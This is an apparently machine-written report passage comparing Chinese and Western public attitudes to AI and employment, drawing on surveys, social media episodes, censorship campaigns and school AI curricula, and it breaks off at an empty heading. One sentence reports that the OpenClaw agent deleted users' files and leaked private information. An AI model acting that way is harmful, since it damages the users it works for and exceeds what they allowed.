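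Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* notes that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help the economy. This is weak evidence that economic expectations explain the excitement, because someone who likes AI will probably give both answers.

Growth may also have given people a general faith in technology. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to the World Values Survey. Of those who gave an opinion, about 57% thought AI was good for humanity. The best predictor of this view was believing that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every country. But the sample included the US and not mainland China, so the result is only weak evidence about Chinese opinion. Other factors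 can also lead to approval, since the most religious and traditional group of countries approved of AI most without having especially high faith in science.

If memories of poverty and growth explained Chinese optimism, older people should be the most hopeful, but Edelman found that older Chinese respondents trusted AI no more than young ones. Perhaps those memories offset a decline in trust with age like the steep one Edelman found in the West. They also can't explain why the share of Chinese workers who expect AI to replace them rose by nine percentage points in a year, since people's memories of the 1980s did not change in that time.

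China's economic growth has slowed. Since the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, according to Sheehan, many young people have failed to find work, and employers have cut pay and stopped promoting people. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks from AI over the coming decade. The risk to jobs rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation. The sample is tiny, but ChinaTalk also describes young people who struggle to live better than their parents did and now doubt all grand promises about the future, including those about AI.

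### The layoffs of the 1990s and the "last bus"

Economic disruption did not lead to better jobs for millions of Chinese workers. In 1997 the government decided to keep control of strategic state enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency" (减员增效). By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs. They lost more than wages, because their work units, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

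The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. The government set up re-employment centres with allowances and training, and gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers. The money was often too little or never arrived, and one local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 people. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

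The researcher Zilan Qian (2026) argues in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that this period taught Chinese people how to respond to AI. Because some grew rich while others lost everything, people came to blame individuals for their own failure. The anthropologist Xiang Biao met villagers in rural Liaoning who looked down on neighbours for not finding work abroad. Officials described the changes as inevitable, which left workers only one permitted response, to adapt before it was too late.

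Xiang describes a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. Around 2000 the opportunity was learning English, and in the 2010s it was learning to code. Qian thinks it is now AI, and that the fear of missing it looks like enthusiasm in a survey. In 2001 a parent might have called English lessons beneficial even if the child never used the language. Similarly, someone who says AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean only that ignoring it is too risky.

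Qian's argument implies that Chinese workers will expect to lose their jobs and will therefore rush to learn AI. It can also explain their hope for the national job market, if they think the country gains when individuals lose. The economist Nie Huihua has compared the 1998 reforms to major surgery the patient needed to survive. People who see AI this way could expect to lose their own jobs and still call the technology good.

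Two survey results support Qian. In Edelman's poll, 85% of Chinese respondents who trusted AI felt that it was being forced on them. In S&P Global's research, 55% of the oldest Chinese internet users feared losing a job to AI, the highest share of any age group. If that group starts at age 55, as it does in the American sample, its members were at least 27 in 1997, old enough to remember the layoffs.

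But if fear were behind the enthusiasm, Chinese people should report more fear than Americans, and they don't. In the S&P Global research, Chinese and American internet users were about equally afraid of losing a job to AI, and young Chinese people were much less likely than young Americans to agree strongly that they were afraid. Chinese respondents may hide their fear from pollsters, but that explanation is hard to disprove because it counts both enthusiasm and a lack of reported fear as signs of hidden fear.

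Qian's point about ambiguous questions is stronger for trust and benefits than for excitement, since people don't usually call something exciting because they feel obliged to use it. She accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s. Her argument would be easier to assess if a pollster compared answers from the north-east and Guangdong, or checked whether Chinese workers who expect to lose their jobs are also the keenest to learn AI.

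### Physical work and desk work

Another explanation is that Chinese people are calm because today's AI mostly does desk work and does not yet threaten most Chinese jobs. This explanation relies on ChinaTalk's estimate that 72% of Chinese workers and 47% of American workers have jobs that they must do in person.

ChinaTalk estimates that blue-collar workers make up 72% of China's workforce, within a range of 70% to 75%. A research centre on new forms of employment, using data from the technology company Tencent, counted more than 400 million blue-collar workers outside farming, or 53% of the workforce. Adding the 22% who work in agriculture gives about 75%. For the US, ChinaTalk starts from official occupational categories. Service occupations make up 16% of the workforce, farming, construction and similar work 9%, and production and transport 12%. These add up to 37%, and shop-floor retail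 workers make up the other ten points of its 47% estimate.

The two totals are counted slightly differently. The Chinese total includes everyone in agriculture, even a farm company's accountant, while the American total counts workers by occupation. The American total also leaves out nurses, surgeons and primary school teachers, who have to work in person but are classed as professionals. The Chinese blue-collar count probably leaves them out too, but they are likely to be a larger share of the American workforce, so including them in both totals would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

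The estimate also assumes that physical work is safe for now. A report by the International Labour Organization, cited in Fortune (2026), found that women were at greater risk than men of losing work to AI, partly because more of them do easily automated jobs such as assembling electronics. China is the world's largest electronics manufacturer, so many of its physical jobs are of this kind.

The job-structure explanation implies the opposite of the main survey finding. If Chinese workers felt protected because they did manual work, fewer of them would expect AI to take their job. The explanation might still hold if online respondents are mostly office workers who fear for their own jobs but know that most of the country works on farms, building sites and delivery bikes. That would produce a high own-job figure and a low job-market figure. But American online panels also contain many office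 workers, and only a quarter of American workers expect AI to replace them.

### Trust in government and pride in technology

People in Silicon Valley fear an AI that nobody can stop, but *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing could simply shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable giving their children AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones.

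When people who trust an institution extend that trust to the technology it develops or controls, psychologists call it trust transfer. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found this pattern in several studies of AI. Country-level figures also fit the pattern. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their own government to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI. The average across the countries surveyed was 54%, and the US was lowest at 31%.

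In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 20 economies, Rice and Wu (2025) found that institutional trust, education, awareness and support for science were all related to people's opinion of AI. Flanders and Nungsari describe the effects on individuals as mostly small. In their own analysis, trust in institutions distinguished people who liked AI from people who didn't, but only in some social groups. They point out that distrust can also lead people to favour AI, because someone who thinks officials are corrupt may prefer a machine.

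Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested the role of the political system itself. They compared the Melbourne survey's averages for 47 countries, including China, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI. A country five points lower on the index, slightly less than the gap between the US and China, scored about two-thirds of a point higher on the survey's acceptance scale. Controlling for age, sex, education, income and knowledge of AI reduced the difference to just under a quarter of a point. With the same controls, the link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically significant.

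The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Differences between individualist and collectivist cultures did not explain it. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest, but did not test, that people who are used to unexplained decisions by officials may mind unexplained decisions by machines less. Their full model fits eleven variables to only 47 countries, which is many for so small a sample. It also can't distinguish real acceptance from self-censorship.

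National pride is harder to measure. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* connects it to the "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars. Chinese schools teach that the country suffered because it industrialised too late. The founders of Huawei and DeepSeek are therefore national heroes, and giving up on AI would risk another defeat.

Pride in particular companies does not seem to be the main cause of Chinese optimism. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, but 78% of Chinese respondents to an Ipsos survey in late 2021 already thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Success in AI also does not always make people proud. American companies lead the field, but Americans are among the people least excited about AI in the world.

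Trust in the government to protect employment could explain why few Chinese people foresee a worse job market. But it would also give workers less reason to expect to lose their own jobs, which makes the share who expect this more surprising. Pride would not explain that share either.

### Daily use

Bai Guo, a professor at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, told The New York Times that people like AI because they find it useful. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and companies have built AI assistants into the apps people use for maps and shopping. Most leading Chinese models are free. More than 600 million people in China use generative AI, about 142% more than a year earlier, according to openDemocracy.

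Familiarity with AI and approval of it are strongly correlated across countries. In Kiss and Rosa-García's data, a country's democracy score alone accounts for 49% of the differences in acceptance. Adding people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and the share with AI training raises that to 88%. But people who like AI are more likely to learn about it, so these figures do not show that familiarity leads to approval. People also rated their own knowledge and skill, and a habit of giving positive answers would raise both those ratings and their approval of AI.

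Changes over time suggest that using AI does not by itself make people like it. In most of the countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, trust fell as more workplaces adopted AI. Young Americans use AI often, yet their opinion of it has worsened faster than that of older people. People's opinion of AI may depend on what they use it for. They probably like a free assistant that books a hospital appointment more than a program that their employer introduced to cut staff.

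Daily use would, however, lead Chinese workers to expect to lose their jobs. They use AI at work far more than Western employees do, so they have had more chances to see it do their tasks. Qian told Fortune that AI may enter different parts of the economy faster in China than elsewhere because the government is so keen to spread it. The share of workers who expect to lose their own jobs also rose between 2025 and 2026, which fits this explanation because firms were adopting AI quickly at the time. Greater use at work accounts for that share better than the other explanations do, but on its own it gives people no reason to be hopeful about the job market.

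### State media

Chinese people also hear more good news about AI than Westerners do. State media have compared taxi drivers' fears about robotaxis to those of the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Censors have removed popular posts about self-driving car crashes. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West. Afra Wang argues in *Mandate of AI* that the industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, while in China the state defines it and uses the industry as one of its instruments.

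*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, suggests that the reasons are practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change. It does not include Xinhua's own coverage among the reasons, but *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* attributes Chinese optimism at least partly to government and media narratives.

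State media cannot create enthusiasm at will. In January 2026 they remade "New Boy", a 1999 hit that celebrated Windows 98, as "New Bot", in praise of AI and robots. According to Qian, the remake flopped, and people went on listening to the original. In March 2026 the *People's Daily* published a commentary arguing that AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls", or livelihoods, but about half of Chinese workers told Ipsos that spring that AI would probably replace them.

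State media also warn people about falling behind. In 2019, one leading state newspaper wrote that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". Chinese readers have therefore heard both that AI will be good for the country and that people who don't keep up will lose out. Anyone who believed both would be excited about AI and hopeful about the job market, but worried about their own position.

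### Why Western publics are pessimistic

American opinion needs explaining as much as Chinese opinion does. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, an average of 52% of respondents across 30 countries were excited about AI products. China was 32 points above that average and the US was 14 points below it, but Americans are the exception on trust in their own government to regulate AI.

Americans do not trust the companies either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) took the share of Americans who trust various groups to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who distrust them. AI companies scored –14, large technology companies –18 and Hollywood –27. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. People who distrust both the companies and the government that is supposed to supervise them have little reason to expect a share of the gains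 from AI.

Experts also point to the lack of a clear public vision in the US of what AI is for. Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) contrasts the US with China, Japan and India, where AI development is more directly tied to national problems. In an ageing country that needs robots to care for old people, for example, the purpose of the technology is clear. American companies talk more about building machines that can do everything people can, which sounds less appealing to workers.

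openDemocracy blames Western culture as well, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. But the stories are old and the pessimism is partly new. The Next Web reports on a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, in which the balance of positive over negative feeling about AI in the US had gone from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. In the UK, net positivity among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 62% in 2023 to 46%. Asian and emerging countries stayed far more optimistic, but China is not on the list of countries that GZERO Media (2026) gives for the survey. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so something else must have changed, and job cuts and the behaviour of AI companies are likelier causes.

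Slow growth may make Western publics gloomier, just as fast growth made Chinese people hopeful. In Edelman's poll, Americans and Britons were about twice as likely as Chinese respondents to expect generative AI to leave people like them behind. But differences in optimism among Western countries don't closely match differences in growth. Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, yet Germans were more excited about AI than the British or the Americans.

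The most likely reason Western workers feel fairly safe in their own jobs is that they have seen less AI in their workplaces and expect it to arrive slowly. Distrust and slow growth don't explain this feeling. Employment law may explain a little of it, since Germans and the French have stronger protection against dismissal than Americans and are somewhat less likely to expect to be replaced, but Chinese workers also have strong protection on paper.

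Western respondents may also say they are pessimistic because complaints can influence policy. Qian observes that Americans who want to regulate or pause AI believe people can still steer it. Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such choice. An American who tells a pollster that AI will ruin the job market may hope politicians will respond, while a Chinese worker with the same fear may see more point in taking a course.

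## How AI and jobs are discussed on social media

The phrase "AI anxiety" (AI焦虑) spread on Chinese social media in the spring of 2026. Searches for it on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, began to climb in mid-February and peaked at over 2 million on 10 March, according to StratNews Global's *China AI Anxiety Reflects the Perils of Breakneck Tech Growth*. The phrase also trended on Weibo, a microblogging site similar to X. Some people were probably looking up a phrase they had just read, so the search count doesn't measure how the searchers felt.

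Chinese posts about AI and work are often about keeping up with other people. American and European posts more often blame employers and AI companies, and anger there more easily leads to strikes and local campaigns. This contrast partly reflects real differences in opinion, but also the influence of the platforms and, in China, censorship.

### Distilling a colleague

In April 2026 a program called colleague.skill (同事.skill) went viral in China. Users feed in a co-worker's chat logs, documents and working habits, and an AI agent then imitates that person's work. Its developer, Tianyi Zhou, published it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it gained more than 6,600 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, in five days. The World of Chinese (2026) traces the idea to late 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let users load "skills" for specialised tasks into its model, Claude.

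Office workers talked of "refining" (炼化) or "distilling" (蒸馏) a colleague, and joked that nobody had to worry any more about the most knowledgeable person in the office leaving. Imitators offered an "ex skill" that recreated a former partner. Ben Jiang writes in *Colleague Skill* that the project caught on as a meme among young workers who already felt insecure. ChinaTalk begins its account of the mood with the line "My 'Skill' is uploaded; my cubicle has been emptied."

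The joke is about skills rather than layoffs, which fits the Tencent survey's finding that people worry about their skills losing value. It also portrays co-workers as rivals. Semafor reports that a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, circulated on WeChat at about the same time. Huang said that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to an AI. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, calls the resulting feeling "fear of being obsolete".

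People who accept Huang's claim can expect to lose their own jobs without expecting the country to have fewer jobs, because colleagues who are better with AI will replace them. Ipsos found this combination of views in China. Social media posts show that this reasoning is circulating, but not how many people reason this way.

### The OpenClaw rush

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can answer emails, manage a calendar or book a hotel. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By early March 2026 crowds were gathering outside the headquarters of Tencent and Baidu, where staff helped people install it. The logo is a lobster, so users called this "raising a lobster" (养龙虾). Several cities offered subsidies of 2 to 10 million yuan to attract developers of open-source projects.

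A market for helping beginners use OpenClaw grew quickly. Online shops sold tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks in a month, and some people made substantial profits by coaching newcomers, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). A home installation cost 500 yuan (about $70), and some people had already paid 199 yuan to have it uninstalled, according to a local newspaper's report, *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). The newspaper advised readers not to follow the crowd blindly.

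The technology blogger Yuan Guoxing told his Weibo readers that to run the agent they would also need a computer costing at least 4,300 yuan or a rented server, and would then pay for every piece of text the model processed. A cheap Chinese model might cost 30 to 80 yuan a month, but real work could cost a hundred yuan a day. He wrote that people who installed the agent worried they couldn't afford it, while those who hadn't were afraid of being left behind.

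Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing whom Sheehan quotes, thought the OpenClaw craze was closer to "grassroots career panic" than to the enthusiasm foreign reporters saw in the crowds. He wrote that Chinese media and short-video platforms had been repeating that people who learned the AI tool would get a high-paying job. Selena Guo of China Policy similarly told ChinaTalk that office workers worry an employer will hire somebody else who knows how to use OpenClaw.

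Searches for "AI anxiety" peaked in the same weeks as the installation events, which supports Zhao. But people may also have queued out of curiosity, and nobody seems to have surveyed them.

The craze did not last. Users found that the agent could delete their files or leak private information, and complaints from self-described "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment*. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reports that by September a Chinese technology site was calling OpenClaw a relic of the past, and the US had more copies of it running than China. Analysts took this as a sign that outsiders had overstated Chinese excitement about AI.

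### Zhihu on the Beijing ruling

When a Beijing arbitration panel ruled in December 2025 against a company that had dismissed an employee because of AI, state media said the decision would give workers peace of mind. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were more sceptical. Stephen G. found that many argued this was just another company trying to lay people off without severance pay.

They pointed out that most employees never go to arbitration because it is tedious and they fear that a case on record will put off future employers. A company that breaks the law therefore risks little, since at worst it pays the severance it already owed. Several users regretted that Chinese labour law does not punish employers more heavily. Another wrote that his company had to hire hundreds of graduates it did not need each year, and that most had left or been laid off a year later.

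These complaints are about employers and weak enforcement, with AI as the latest excuse. Many American workers suspect the same of their own employers.

### How officials shape what stays visible

China's internet regulator runs frequent campaigns against content it considers harmful. In February 2026 it began a month-long clean-up before the Spring Festival holiday, whose targets included AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" (Jiang Chenglong, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). Another campaign that year targeted "malicious hyping" of information about companies (Sinocism, 2026, *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright*). In May the regulator announced penalties for more than 98,000 independent accounts for faults such as failing to cite sources (Li, 2026, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading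 publishing*).

Such broad categories give officials a lot of discretion. A worker who accuses a named employer of replacing staff with AI could plausibly be targeted under either of the first two campaigns.

Official commentary also tries to manage public anxiety about AI. Sheehan describes an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The newspaper called OpenClaw, an AI agent, an "emotional amplifier" for people's fear of being left behind. It asked technology companies not to exaggerate what their products could do, and told platforms to stop playing up the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026), published earlier in the same newspaper, had warned about the agent's security.

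Official pressure therefore discourages some alarming advertisements for AI courses as well as criticism of AI. State media had earlier spread similar alarm. On 11 February 2023, according to What's on Weibo, the state broadcaster CCTV published a list of ten professions that ChatGPT could replace, and a hashtag asking whether it would replace teachers trended on Weibo.

Much discontent stays online. Liu's commentary in the state-run *China Daily*, *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option* (2026), openly discussed workers' fears about colleague.skill. In July 2026, AI companion services shut down many virtual characters as new rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) documents how users of Xiaohongshu, a photo-sharing app known abroad as RedNote, campaigned against the removals and shared advice on saving their chat histories.

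Collective action by workers is more sensitive. Sheehan heard that taxi drivers in Wuhan had paralysed a robotaxi service by booking and cancelling rides, but he found no trace of this online and couldn't tell whether it was a rumour or censors had removed the evidence.

A complaint that stays online is therefore good evidence that some people hold the view and that censors tolerate it. The absence of a complaint is much weaker evidence that people don't hold the view, especially if the complaint would have called on others to act. A drop in angry posts may reflect a clean-up campaign rather than a change of mood. Officials see more than the public because they monitor the posts they remove, and Sheehan thinks this makes the Party very attentive to what people are angry or afraid about.

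### Layoffs, artists and graduates in the West

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) cites figures from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi showing that technology companies announced more than 400,000 layoffs between 2022 and 2026. Executives often linked the cuts to AI. Critics call this "AI washing" and argue that investors may prefer a company that replaces people with software to one that hired too many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

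*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) mapped posts about AI on "antiwork", a forum on the American discussion site Reddit. It found groups of users who blamed AI firings on billionaires' greed and discussed profits that companies don't share with their workers. Others complained that they had to correct the AI's mistakes, or that employers advertised jobs they never filled. More positive users hoped that AI would give workers more free time.

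Artists have organised against AI as well as complaining about it. In December 2022, illustrators filled the portfolio site ArtStation with images rejecting AI-generated art. Hollywood actors made AI replicas an issue in their 2023 strike, and in February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest against British plans to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

Chinese performers have the same grievance. In March 2026, several well-known voice actors publicly objected to companies copying their voices. They have no union that could strike for them, so they depend on state media and the courts, according to ChinaTalk.

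Some American graduates have jeered at speakers who praised AI at their graduations. These graduates have spent years, and often borrowed heavily, to qualify for the office jobs that AI companies say they will automate. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of education forums on Reddit, quotes a commenter who had £90,000 of student debt and no job, and blamed AI. Chinese graduates face similar prospects, but jeering an official speaker would be riskier in China.

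### Why data centres cause little protest in China

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, are a major political issue in the US. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. In Europe, a party opposed to a planned Meta data centre won the March 2022 local election in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, and Meta dropped the plan that year.

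Chinese internet users rarely complain about data centres or the water they use. One reason is that the US is building much more AI computing capacity than China, so fewer Chinese people live near a new site.

ChinaTalk's main explanation is land ownership. In the US, a homeowner beside a proposed site can refuse to sell, go to court or organise the neighbours. The government can force a sale, but this is so unpopular that developers rarely ask for it. In Chinese cities, the state owns the land and residents have only a right to use it for a limited time. Rural land belongs to the village collectively. In theory, villagers can lease it to an operator and share the rent, which would give them a reason to welcome a data centre, but village heads often make the deal without the villagers' meaningful consent.

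Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University, told ChinaTalk that the collective decision overrides the rights of people living next door. China's environmental reviews are also weaker, which removes another way of delaying a project. Many city residents grew up beside factories, so a data centre may not seem much of a nuisance to them. Electricity prices may matter as well, because the Chinese state sets household rates and a new data centre does not directly raise the neighbours' bills.

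Censorship does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people also complained little in person to a student who did field research in Guizhou, a poor south-western province that the government has made a data-centre hub. Taxi drivers and other residents told her that the centres had "pretty much no impact" on them. Temporary workers build the centres, outsiders take the technical jobs, and young locals still leave for better prospects. Residents mostly associated the industry with the Big Data Expo each August, when schools close and families look round the exhibitions.

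Americans who oppose AI in general can use planning disputes over data centres to slow it down, even if their real worry is jobs or safety. Opponents in China cannot do this, so the lack of data-centre protests there is weak evidence of what people think of AI.

### What text-mining studies find

For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), Lai, Ran and colleagues collected 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to September 2024 that contained any of 18 search terms related to generative AI. They trained a program on 2,200 hand-labelled posts to pick out those about AI's effects on society, then used a DeepSeek language model to label each by topic and attitude to AI. The final dataset contained 152,485 posts. In a sample of 200 posts, the model's labels matched those of human coders for 88% of posts on main topic and 80% on attitude.

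The table gives the share of these posts that touched on each of the six commonest topics. A post could have more than one.

| Topic | Share of posts on AI's social effects |
|---|---|
| Work, productivity and industrial use | 37.3% |
| Visions of the future with AI | 15.1% |
| Creative content and originality | 14.4% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 13.4% |
| Governance and regulation | 11.9% |
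| Education and AI skills | 11.3% |

The 37.3% also includes posts about doing office work faster and about AI in factories, and most posts in the category were neutral or purely informative, so the share that feared job losses was smaller. By contrast, 83% of posts on misinformation and deepfakes were negative. Few Chinese users raised long-term and existential risk, but 62.2% of the posts about it were negative.

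The share of posts about work fell by about eight points over the period, while the shares about education and emotional relationships with AI rose. Lai and colleagues found no clear change in attitudes after adjusting for topic and search term. Their data end about 18 months before the OpenClaw rush, so they can't show whether attitudes became more negative in 2026.

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* sorted roughly 250,000 items from Reddit's education forums. About 10.2% expressed anxiety about the writer's own career, for example by asking which degrees were safe from AI, while only 0.9% discussed AI replacing whole professions. In surveys, by contrast, Americans are more pessimistic about the national job market than about their own jobs. The difference is not surprising, because students choosing a degree go to forums for advice about their own careers.

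Few studies directly compare Chinese and Western discussions, and those that do are not mainly about jobs. *AI privacy in context* compared discussions of AI and privacy on Weibo and Twitter, now X. Twitter users stressed the risks and wanted systemic change. Weibo users wrote less about risks and more about benefits, and their posts were closer to what institutions said. They may have agreed with the institutions or avoided contradicting them in public. *中美社交媒体关于DeepSeek的讨论主题识别与对比* (2025), a Chinese study, compared posts about DeepSeek on Weibo and X and found that their themes differed, including on policy and risk.

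### What counting posts misses

Whether posts about AI are mostly positive or mostly negative can depend on the platform. *Public emotions on Internet* (2023) measured the emotions in posts about new AI tools on Weibo, the video site Bilibili and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Only Douyin had more negative posts than positive ones. Studies that cover only Weibo, such as the one by Lai and colleagues, may therefore miss some of the unhappiest users.

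The way researchers choose posts can affect their findings. Bose asked whether optimistic posts about AI and work spread further on X than posts about job losses. When he searched for phrases such as "AI took my job", he found no significant difference. When he took posts from 20 accounts he had hand-picked, the optimists' posts received about three times as many likes and shares, and in the combined data of 763 posts about four times as many. The pattern did not appear in 647 Reddit posts.

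The result from the chosen accounts is weak. The optimists included Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while the other side was mostly journalists and critics rather than laid-off workers. Bose reports an average following of 725,000 for the critics' posts, which is exactly the following of the most-followed critic, Trung Phan. The average can be that high only if every post came from Phan's account, so unless the figure is a mistake, Bose compared a few famous executives with one journalist.

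Software that reads only text misses information in images. Researchers studying the AI-companion shutdown on Xiaohongshu kept the images because users often put important information in screenshots without repeating it in words. Software can also misread jokes. It could easily label a post about "distilling" a colleague as neutral talk about productivity when the writer is afraid for her job.

Researchers who collect posts long after they were written can't recover those that users or censors have deleted. Studies of social media posts also leave out people who never post, such as the taxi drivers in Guizhou who had to think for a few seconds before they could say what the data centres meant to them.

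## What schools and textbooks teach about AI's risks

In 2025 China's Ministry of Education published a guide on how schools and pupils may use generative AI. The guide warns pupils against cheating, copying and giving away personal data, but mentions neither job loss nor losing control of AI. American and European school documents devote more space to AI's effects on society, and one American framework includes employment. Mentions of catastrophic risk are rare in all of these documents. Nobody appears to have studied whether such lessons change public opinion.

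### What Chinese guidelines prescribe

The ministry's main reason for teaching AI is economic. In a November 2024 notice, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it told schools to help "build a talent reserve" for "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for high-technology growth. Two guides followed in May 2025, according to People's Daily (*China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools*, 2025). One sets out what each age group should learn about AI, and the other covers the use of generative AI.

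The table draws on a summary of the first guide in the Australian Department of Education's *China’s approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) and on the text of the second guide, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025).

| Stage | What pupils learn | Rule on generative AI | Values and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
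| Primary | Trying out speech and image recognition, simple visual programming | No independent use of open-ended tools | AI's strategic role, misinformation |
| Junior high | Basics of machine learning, building simple AI agents | Some analysis of the logic of generated content | AI's strategic value, misinformation |
| Senior high | Generative AI and its effects on society, building simple models | Exploratory study of how the technology works | "AI sovereignty", balancing innovation with ethical risks |

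Misinformation is the only specific risk in the Australian summary. The summary's entries on values for primary and junior high schools are almost identical, so one may be a copying mistake.

The ministry's own guide is mostly about misuse by pupils. Pupils should "avoid simply copying content generated by GenAI tools in their homework", never cheat with AI, check good textbooks first, keep personal information out of the tools and respect copyright. The ministry also warns schools and parents about relying on AI too much, and asks administrators to watch for bias against disadvantaged groups. But it allows some uses that worry many Western parents, such as pupils confiding in an AI assistant about study anxiety, if teachers and parents supervise.

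The ministry mentions employment only indirectly. It says schools that use AI to help assess pupils should concentrate on abilities such as "creativity and critical thinking that AI cannot replace". A pupil could infer that AI can replace other abilities, but the ministry doesn't discuss what that would mean for work. It also asks for "safety and controllability", which here means protecting data, reviewing ethics and supervising content rather than preventing runaway AI. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, so a lesson on AI 安全 may be about topics such as passwords.

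The ministry's older curriculum standard for information technology, from 2022, goes a little further. It covers grades 1 to 9, roughly ages 6 to 15. It introduces personal information in grades 1 and 2, threats to data in grades 3 and 4, and intellectual property and harmful content in grades 5 and 6. In grades 7 to 9, pupils should "correctly understand" AI's influence on society and the challenges it poses to ethics and safety. They should also understand why China needs technology it controls itself. A sample exam question about a car park that reads number plates asks pupils which step uses AI and what data the system collects. It doesn't ask how the system affects parking attendants' jobs.

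Officials name other risks when they write for administrators. Beijing's plan for using AI in education mentions ethics, ideology and lazy thinking. "Ideology" presumably includes the danger that a chatbot will contradict the Party. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, issued with four other government bodies in April 2026, lists fraud, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and exam "rat races".

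The 2026 plan treats jobs as a matter of employability. Under the plan, colleges should assess AI's "structural impact" on vocational education and update their courses accordingly. The plan also adds AI to a scheme of at least 1,000 short "micro-majors" and 1,000 skills courses meant to help students find work. A student would learn from this that AI changes which skills employers want, and that the sensible response is to acquire those skills. This is close to the "last bus" thinking that Qian describes among adults.

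### How much time risk gets

Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make AI lessons compulsory throughout its schools, according to *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025). Since autumn 2025, its schools have had to provide at least eight class hours a year. They can teach AI separately or within other subjects, such as information technology (Xinhua, *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools*, 2025).

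Beijing's minimum of eight class hours of AI a year is less than 1% of the roughly 900 to 1,200 lessons that Chinese pupils in grades 1 to 9 have annually. *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (Yang, 2025) lists the curriculum's three parts as understanding AI, applying it, and ethics and social responsibility. If a school divided the minimum equally among them, ethics would get fewer than three lessons a year, and those would also have to cover privacy, plagiarism and misinformation.

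Other places require similar amounts. Guangdong province asks for at least six hours a year in grades 1 to 4, ten in grades 5 to 9, and one every two weeks in grades 10 and 11, according to the Australian Department of Education. *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025) reports that Hangzhou requires ten hours in every grade. Gansu, a poorer province in the north-west, lists AI safety and ethics as one of seven areas of work in its plan for 2025 to 2030.

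In Guangzhou, Guangdong's capital, the city's measures for 2025 to 2027 propose a general AI course for vocational schools, designed around employers' future needs. Teachers would show how medicine and manufacturing use AI so that students see its relevance to their careers. The course aims to prepare these teenagers to use AI at work, though they may have more reason than other pupils to ask which jobs will remain.

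### What happens in classrooms

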